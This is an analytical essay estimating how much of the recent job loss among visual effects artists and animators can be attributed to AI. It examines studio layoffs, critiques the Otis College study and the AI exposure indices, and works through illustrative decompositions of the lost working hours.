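Disney cut jobs repeatedly in 2026 under its new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro. It merged its marketing departments in January, eliminated about 1,000 positions in April and several hundred in July, and made more cuts in September. In November, *Disney's Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming* (Lang, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that thousands more would follow and that Disney had asked some managers to cut yearly costs by 20%. Disney's operating income had risen by 21% in the third quarter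 of its financial year, so the company was not in distress. *Disney lays off hundreds in film, TV as industry woes linger* (Buckley, 2025) had reported an earlier round of cuts in June 2025.

D'Amaro told staff in an April memo that the company needed "a more agile and technologically-enabled workforce". Many readers took this to mean AI, especially after reports that Marvel Studios had laid off much of the small team that designs its characters and costumes. Kotaku (2026) quoted fans who were sure of it, but also Forbes, which had found no sign that AI was the reason for these cuts.

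The size of the cut is also disputed. Popverse's *Marvel layoffs hit around 7% of staff, impacting movies, TV, and comics* (2026) reports that it affected fewer than 50 people across Marvel, including finance, legal and comics staff. Its sources inside Marvel denied that only a skeleton crew remained on the design team.

A few weeks later the rumour appeared in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. AI writes some of the monitor's text. *Disney Replaces Marvel Artists with AI, Leading to Mass Layoffs and Outcry* (2026) states as fact that AI systems trained on the artists' own work had replaced nearly the whole design team. It also says that Disney had laid off 8% of its workforce, but 8% was the estimate for Marvel alone. Adding up entries like this one will overcount AI layoffs.

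Tom Bancroft, an animator who worked on *The Lion King*, had talked to some of the artists about the layoffs. "It wasn't necessarily because of AI," he told Kinchlow (2026), in *Former Disney Animator*, though he thought AI was part of it. His main explanation was that studios no longer want permanent staff and prefer to hire freelancers as needed. If he is right, some of these artists may do similar work for Marvel again, but with less security and without being counted as employees.

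### Netflix

Netflix cut about 1,000 jobs in October 2026, roughly 6% of its workforce. Three months earlier it had told shareholders about the use of generative AI on some 300 titles, but most of the cuts fell on product, technology, legal and human resources staff. In *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs*, Lang (2026) names two animation managers who lost their jobs but could not establish whether any artists did.

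Netflix buys most of its effects from vendors, so if it needed fewer artists, that would mostly show up as smaller orders to those companies.

### Skydance

Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery for $111 billion in October 2026 and ended up with $87 billion of debt. On 9 November it told shareholders how it would save at least $6 billion a year within three years. Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, lists the parts:

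| Area | Yearly saving | How | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations | $2.2 billion | Merging departments, less office space | Yes, for administrative work |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging streaming and computer systems | Yes, for writing code |
| Outside contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion | Fewer vendors, cheaper contracts | No |
| Marketing | $1 billion | Combined campaigns, less promotion | No |

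The list does not include film production. The chief executive, David Ellison, said AI would make films faster and cheaper to produce, but indicated that the forecasts don't yet include those savings. The company has not said how much of the $6 billion depends on AI.

The debt alone is enough to explain Skydance's savings plan. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, $87 billion of debt costs about $6.1 billion a year, slightly more than the company hopes to save. Merging any two large media companies also creates duplicate departments, such as payroll and marketing.

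Skydance has signalled to investors that it could cut up to 8,000 jobs, about half of Warner Bros.' staff in the United States and Canada, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs* (Lang, 2026). The figure comes from one unnamed source, and Skydance declined to comment. Nobody has said how many of the 8,000 are artists' jobs.

The merger could reduce animation work regardless of what AI tools can do. In November Skydance put one executive in charge of Nickelodeon, Cartoon Network, Adult Swim and Warner Bros.' television animation. When Skydance merged with Paramount in 2025, the new company laid off more than 2,000 people, including the head of Paramount Animation, according to a timeline by the University of California San Diego's MacroLab. One owner with four animation brands will probably order fewer series than four separate owners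 would.

### How much a stated reason is worth

Ellison's remarks show why these statements are hard to use as evidence. He told investors that every discipline in the business would use AI and become more productive, and in the same presentation he called AI a tool that "will never be a replacement" for artists. Skydance's shares had lost more than 30% of their value within two months of the deal, so the company had good reason to promise savings, but it also needs artists, unions and audiences to tolerate them.

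Other employers also have reasons, to varying degrees, to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A company that cut jobs because it overspent on series may prefer to talk about technology, which makes the cuts sound planned. A studio whose AI tools have replaced some artists has reason to keep quiet, since a vague phrase in a Marvel memo was enough to start an outcry.

Such statements can't settle whether AI caused the layoffs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI is the main cause of 10 rounds of layoffs out of 100, and half of those 10 employers admit it. Of the other 90, 5% name AI anyway to please investors. About 9.5 employers then name AI, and it is the main cause for only 5 of them, or 53%. Among the 90.5 that don't name it, AI is the main cause for 5.5%, so silence lowers the chance from 10% but doesn't rule AI out.

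The jobs an employer cuts are better evidence of whether AI was the cause than the reasons it gives. If a vendor with steady orders laid off its rotoscopers and kept its compositors, AI would be the likely cause. Technicolor closed whole offices, including accountants' jobs, which suggests the cause was financial. But almost no employers publish which occupations they cut, so this evidence is rarely available.

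### Cutting before the savings arrive

Artists can also lose work before AI saves any hours, if clients cut budgets because they expect savings. Mathieu Raynault warned in VFX Voice that the expectation of cheaper effects, along with economic fluctuations and political uncertainty, could lead studio heads to tighten budgets. In the same article, Sébastien Moreau, the president of Rodeo FX, instead expected the economy to squeeze budgets first, and saw AI as one of the tools that would then help vendors cope.

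In a hypothetical case, a vendor charges $10 million for a film's effects and spends $9.6 million of that on wages. The client has heard that AI saves a lot of time and offers $8.5 million for the next film. The tools save only 6%, so the work costs $9.02 million and the vendor would lose about $520,000. To earn its usual 4% margin, it has to cut wages by 15%, to $8.16 million. Savings from AI cover 6 points of that cut, and the other 9 are needed because the client expected AI to save more.

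The vendor can make up those 9 points by sending shots to Mumbai, hiring cheaper juniors or using unpaid overtime. Job figures would then attribute the job losses to outsourcing or a lack of money. If the vendor had to explain its layoffs, it could truthfully say that the client had cut the budget.

Competition between vendors makes the problem worse. Suppose five vendors bid for the same film, each with costs of $9.6 million, and they expect AI to save 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% respectively. The most optimistic vendor wins with a bid of $8 million. If the real saving is 6%, it loses about $1 million on the job. The winner is the vendor that most overestimated the savings, and clients quote its price to other vendors next time.

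Few vendors could absorb many such mistakes. Cinesite, which runs more than a dozen studios, lost $29 million in its 2024 financial year, according to Cartoon Brew. Skydance's plan to save $1.4 billion on contractors and suppliers could put more pressure on prices, though the company hasn't said how much of the savings will come from effects studios.

It is unknown how often clients already cut budgets this way, because vendors keep their bids private and Raynault was describing what could happen. Comparing bids for similar shots in 2022 and 2026, along with the hours artists actually worked, would show how often this happens.

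## How much of the job loss can be put down to AI

Vendors keep their bids and timesheets private, so economists trying to separate AI from other causes have to use employment statistics. Otis College published the most thorough attempt in April 2026. Its researchers, Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, used payroll records to count creative jobs in California and found that they fell from 848,000 in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. They concluded that AI was not responsible for the loss.

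The creative economy figures cover nine sectors, including fashion, architecture and advertising. The film, television and sound sector lost 29.6% of its jobs. It makes up 19% of creative employment, so it lost roughly 48,000 to 59,000 jobs, depending on whether the 19% describes the start or the end of the period. Either way, that is close to half of all the creative jobs lost.

The conclusion is based mainly on a shift-share analysis and on indices of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Neither method is well suited to detecting an effect on visual effects artists.

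### What a shift-share analysis can find

Shift-share analysis splits a region's job change into a national, an industry and a regional part. For an industry that starts with $E$ jobs in a state,

$$\Delta E = E\,g + E\,(g_i - g) + E\,(g_{is} - g_i),$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of all American jobs, $g_i$ is the industry's growth rate across the country, and $g_{is}$ is its growth rate in the state.

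A hypothetical state with 200,000 film jobs loses 30% of them, while film jobs nationwide fall by 27% and all American jobs grow by 3%. The state's loss of 60,000 jobs splits into a national part (a gain of 6,000), an industry part (a loss of 60,000) and a regional part (a loss of 6,000). The regional part is the same whether AI caused all of the nationwide fall in film jobs or none of it.

Adler and Osman use a shift-share calculation to assign half of California's creative losses, 57,000 jobs, to regional factors, which they blame on the state's costs. Prices there are about 11% above the national average and housing costs more than 50% above it, so employers tend to add lower-paid jobs elsewhere. The other half covers nationwide changes in creative industries, including any losses that AI caused across the country. Adler and Osman attribute this half to restructuring, such as the end of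 the streaming boom. That explanation is reasonable, but it is based on their knowledge of the industry, not on the shift-share calculation.

The study tested one way that AI could have caused the regional half of the job loss. California's employers might have replaced workers with AI faster than employers elsewhere, to escape the state's high costs. California should then have fallen furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI, and it didn't. But the study also reports that 21% of California's businesses use AI, compared with 20% nationally. If AI spread at the same speed in California as elsewhere, comparing the two would not reveal the jobs lost to AI, however many there were.

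Film also accounts for little of the regional half. Adler and Osman name the four sectors with the largest California-specific losses, and film is not among them. The smallest of those four losses is 4,000 jobs, so California's own conditions account for at most 4,000 of film's 48,000 or more lost jobs, less than a tenth. The sector figures need some caution because they can't add up to the total of 57,000. The four named sectors lost 17,100 jobs, and the other five can't have lost more than 4,000 each, which makes at most 37,100.

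American film and sound recording lost 27% of its jobs between August 2022 and August 2026, according to *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (Gioino, 2026). That is not much less than California's 29.6% loss by 2025.

California's film slump looks close to the national one partly because the state is such a large part of the industry that its own losses pull down the national average. If a state has 40 of every 100 film jobs and loses 35% of them, while the rest of the country loses 20%, the national fall is 26%. The state's losses are then 9 points worse than the national figure but 15 points worse than the rest of the country's. Some of the apparent national slump may therefore be work leaving Los Angeles.

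For film, then, nearly all of the loss sits in the part of the analysis that can't tell AI from cancelled series.

### How the indices score effects artists

Adler and Osman used three indices of exposure to AI and found that, on each one, the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than the rest of California's economy. Writers, software developers and artists had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, whose work seems much less exposed, had lost them. Employers advertise two to three times as many jobs in highly exposed occupations as in less exposed ones, and this gap has not narrowed since 2019.

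This result is evidence against the idea that AI is destroying creative jobs in general, but it is much weaker evidence about one small occupation. Suppose a group of exposed workers contains 90 software developers and 10 effects artists. If developer jobs grow by 8% and artist jobs fall by a third, total employment in the group still grows by about 4%.

There is also the question of what the indices score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a guide from August 2026, describes two of the three that Otis used:

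- The ability-based index, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, comes from a survey that asked people whether ten AI applications were related to abilities that workers need. Its data are from 2020.
- The task-based index comes from human experts and GPT-4, who judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Its data are from 2023.

The bureau warns that these indices assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that most of them leave out image and video generation. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) later adapted the ability-based index to language models and ranked telemarketers and teachers of literature, languages and history among the most affected. Because that ranking covers language models, it is a poor guide to how video generators affect compositors.

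Singulariki, a website that collects published scores for each occupation, lists these scores for special effects artists and animators. Otis did not use the indices in the last two rows.

| Index | Score | Rank among occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | 0.7 | 65th percentile |
| Task-based, language model alone | 0.1 | not given |
| Task-based, half credit for added software | 0.5 | not given |
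| Task-based, full credit for added software | 1.0 | 95th percentile |
| Microsoft, from conversations with its Copilot assistant | 0.1 | 43rd percentile |
| International Labour Organization, 2025 | 49% | 88th percentile |

(The last score is for graphic and multimedia designers, the nearest match in the international list of occupations.)

The task-based score rates between a tenth and all of an effects artist's tasks as exposed to AI, depending on how much credit the raters gave to software that someone might build around a language model. With full credit for that software, effects artists are well inside the most exposed quarter of American occupations, but they are outside it on the ability-based index.

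Otis does not report a separate result for effects artists and animators, and knowing whether they were in the exposed group wouldn't help much. If they weren't, the group's growth has no bearing on them. If they were, the group grew while employers cut a third of their effects artists and animators, so the average doesn't show that loss.

The indices also disagree with one another in general. Schaal (2025) notes in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that a patent-based index has a correlation of only 0.31 with the ability-based one, so each explains about a tenth of the variation in the other. Indices that predate language models are barely correlated with newer ones. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, cites a survey by Bick and colleagues in which the existing measures explained only around half of the differences in who uses AI.

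The task-based index does better than most. Schaal cites a correlation above 0.7 between the index and people's use of Microsoft's assistant, though that assistant mostly handles text. Even a perfect index would measure only the overlap between AI and a job's tasks, and the bureau stresses that this overlap does not imply job loss. So neither growth nor decline in exposed jobs would prove whether AI does harm.

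### The 43% and the authors' likely replies

The Census Bureau survey that Otis cites could support the argument that AI destroyed the jobs, contrary to Otis's own conclusion. The survey found that 43% of film and sound companies use AI, about twice the national rate, as well as 46% of publishing companies and 41% of broadcasters. These industries also lost jobs fastest, with employment in California's traditional media down 33.8%.

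A loose match between AI use and job losses would be weak evidence that AI caused the losses, because publishers were losing jobs long before ChatGPT and the survey doesn't show what companies use AI for. But Adler and Osman rely on a loose mismatch between AI exposure and job losses, which is about as weak.

The researchers would probably reply that the industry part of the loss can be explained without AI, because producers ordered far less and film production was shedding jobs before the public could use a video generator. None of the people they interviewed had seen AI replace a whole role. They would probably add that a large effect should have shown up in at least one of the three indices, and that the 43% mostly reflects office work.

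These are good arguments against the idea that AI caused most of film's losses. They are weak against the idea that it caused a tenth or a fifth of them, because a loss of that size would go unnoticed in a sector that fell by 30% for other reasons. Adler and Osman also write in one heading that AI "isn't responsible" for the shrinking creative economy, but in their recommendations that the downturn is "not primarily the result of AI", which is the claim their evidence supports.

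Payroll records also leave out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts the whole occupation at 51,900 people in 2025. About 32,700 of them worked for themselves, down from about 35,400 a year earlier. Otis's method has no way to register those 2,700 people, and a client who stops hiring freelancers seems at least as likely a place for AI to act as a studio's permanent staff. (In the same edition the bureau dropped its forecast of 2% growth for the occupation over ten years. It now expects none.)

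At the study's launch, which the technology company Snap hosted, Osman said that creative wages in California had risen by 23%, which suggested that most of the lost jobs were lower-paid ones (Snap Foundation, *2026 Otis College Report on the Creative Economy Focuses on AI’s Impact*, 2026). That fits AI as an explanation just as well as it fits California's high costs, since AI tools are best at beginners' tasks.

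### The 200,000 lost jobs

A much more alarming figure appeared in September 2026, when Politano (2026) calculated in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that America had lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries over four years, roughly 50,000 of them in the last year. Two days later the technology site Futurism reported the figure under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*. In that article, Wilkins (2026) described the four years as the period since ChatGPT became available.

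Politano writes that it is extremely difficult to prove how many arts jobs AI has destroyed, and lists Hollywood mergers, production moving abroad and the rise of social media creators as other causes. The essay's main evidence for AI's role is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. Gioino puts the growth in performing arts and spectator sports at about 67,000 jobs over the same four years.

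That contrast is an informal difference-in-differences, which is valid only if the two groups were on the same trend before AI arrived, and they were not. Newspapers and magazines had been declining for decades, the streaming bust hurt film and television but not football, and audiences were probably still returning to theatres and stadiums after the pandemic. A gap between the groups would have opened without AI, but nobody has estimated how large.

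The timing of the job losses is even weaker evidence that AI caused them than the contrast is. Film production employment peaked in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, because the streaming boom ended then. Employment measured from the top of a boom will fall afterwards, and anything else that happened around the peak can look like the cause. ChatGPT was also a text program when it was released, and image and video generators reached the public at other times, so there is no particular reason to measure job losses among effects artists from November 2022. Theatres and stadiums added 67,000 jobs after the same date, and that doesn't show that ChatGPT created them.

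The urbanist Richard Florida, who coined the term "creative class", told Gioino, "I'm not sure his numbers are right". Florida is not neutral, since Otis College thanks him for supporting its study. But the totals vary a good deal depending on which industries are included, as a comparison with Gioino's own count and one by Axios shows.

| Count | Industries | Jobs lost in about four years | Film and sound's part |
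|---|---|---|---|
| Gioino | Film and sound, broadcasting and streaming, publishing | 189,000 | 120,000 |
| Politano | Creative industries, including graphic design | more than 200,000 | more than 100,000 |
| Axios | The whole information sector, including telecoms and web hosting | 370,000 | about a third |

Much of the difference between Gioino's and Politano's estimates comes from publishing, where Gioino counts about 40,000 lost jobs (up to 2025 only) and Politano more than 70,000. Their counts for film and sound are close, between roughly 100,000 and 125,000, so Florida's doubts matter little here. The film figure is reliable, but people have drawn doubtful conclusions from it.

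### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists have found firmer signs that AI is affecting the jobs of young workers in other trades. Schaal summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. Schaal also cites Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who found that companies that adopted AI cut their early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

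None of these main results is about effects artists or animators. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is notable among software developers and customer service representatives. They also ranked occupations with the task-based index, on which an animator can score anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0. The studies make it more plausible that a studio using AI would hire fewer juniors before it dismissed anyone senior, but they can't be used to estimate AI's effect on rotoscoping jobs.

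### Combining the causes: an illustration

There is no direct estimate for the occupation, so the best available tool is the identity $L = W \times h \times s$, where $W$ is orders, $h$ is hours per shot and $s$ is the local share. The calculations below are illustrative, and their inputs are unmeasured assumptions chosen to be plausible.

Suppose that orders have fallen by 25%, that AI has cut hours per shot by 6%, and that the local share has not changed. The 25% is a little worse than the fall of about a fifth suggested by production budgets. The 6% is the starting case from the earlier estimate of what the tools save. Then

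$$0.75 \times 0.94 = 0.705,$$

so artists work 29.5% fewer hours.

How much of that is due to AI? Without AI, hours would have fallen by 25%, so AI added 4.5 points, or 15% of the loss. But if AI had arrived first and the orders had fallen afterwards, AI would have taken 6 points, or 20%. Neither order is more correct than the other. Logarithms avoid the choice and give

$$\frac{\ln 0.94}{\ln 0.705} \approx 0.18,$$

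or 18% of the loss.

That is one guess among many, and the employment figures can't choose between them. American employers had 33% fewer effects artists and animators in May 2025 than in May 2023. If hours fell as much as jobs, all three of these combinations fit:

| Case | Orders | Hours per shot (AI) | Local share | Total hours | AI's part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −25% | −1.5% | −10% | −33.5% | 4% |
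| Middle | −25% | −6% | −5% | −33.0% | 15% |
| High | −20% | −12% | −5% | −33.1% | 32% |

Of the roughly 10,000 jobs that employers cut, AI would account for about 400 in the low case, 1,500 in the middle case and 3,200 in the high case. In the low case, repairs take up most of the time that artists save, and in the high case, every client allows AI. The changes in local share are not extreme, given that Quebec lost far more than 10% of its effects jobs after it cut its tax credit.

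The lower half of this range is more plausible for job losses that had already happened by May 2025. Netflix did not use generated final footage in an original series until that year, and clients rarely allowed such shots before then. The high case better describes what could happen after 2026.

A much larger effect is hard to reconcile with the total loss. If AI had cut hours per shot by 38%, as the most optimistic assumptions about the tools imply, that alone would have removed more hours than the observed loss. Orders or the local share would have had to rise to make up the difference, but all the available evidence indicates that orders fell.

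AI probably also affects the number of orders, which the calculation has so far left out. In the simple case, hours fell 29.5%. If cheaper shots lead producers to order more, with a 0.5% rise in orders for every 1% fall in price, AI has added about 3% to orders while cutting hours per shot by 6%. The other causes must then have cut orders by about 27%, and AI's share of the loss drops from 18% to 9%.

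If clients instead ordered 3% less work because they expected AI to save money, the resulting job loss would also be due to AI, and AI's share of the total would rise to 26%. Small changes in how producers respond to AI affect this estimate about as much as the tools do.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

If orders and location don't depend on AI, its part of the loss comes down to two numbers. Let $x$ be the fall in hours per shot that AI caused, and $y$ the fall in total hours from all causes, both as fractions. Then AI's part is

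$$\frac{\ln(1-x)}{\ln(1-y)}.$$

Better counts of films and series, which get most of the industry's attention, wouldn't help much on their own in working out how much of the job loss is due to AI. They show how much of the rest came from fewer orders and how much from work moving elsewhere.

The most useful quantity to measure would be $x$. With the total loss fixed at 33%, narrowing the estimate of $x$ from 1.5–12% to 5–7% would narrow AI's share of the loss from 4–32% to 13–18%.

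A vendor with timesheets could estimate how much labor AI saves by comparing a client that allows AI with one that forbids it, using shots of similar difficulty from before and after the vendor adopted AI. If hours per shot fell from 50 to 44 (12%) for the first client and from 50 to 49 (2%) for the second, AI would seem to have cut hours per shot by about 10%. The second client's 2% accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as faster computers or better training. If the first client's shots make up half of the vendor's hours, the saving across the studio is about 5%.

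Vendors have a good reason not to share their hours, because clients would see how much time the vendors had saved. A union or trade body could collect the hours without naming the studios.

The total, $y$, is also uncertain, because the 33% leaves out the self-employed. Suppose AI has cut hours per shot by 6%. If total hours fell by only 25%, because studios kept people on and freelancers stayed fairly busy, AI accounts for 22% of the fall. If freelancers lost so much work that total hours fell by 45%, AI accounts for 10%. A yearly survey of the same artists would settle how far total hours fell.

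Counting effects shots instead of productions would show whether AI changes how much work producers order. ProdPro and Luminate track productions, so a series with 200 effects shots counts the same as one with 2,000. If shots per production rise in the budget ranges where clients allow AI and stay flat where they don't, producers are spending some of the savings on more effects work. That would reduce the share of job losses due to AI, but current figures don't show whether it is happening.
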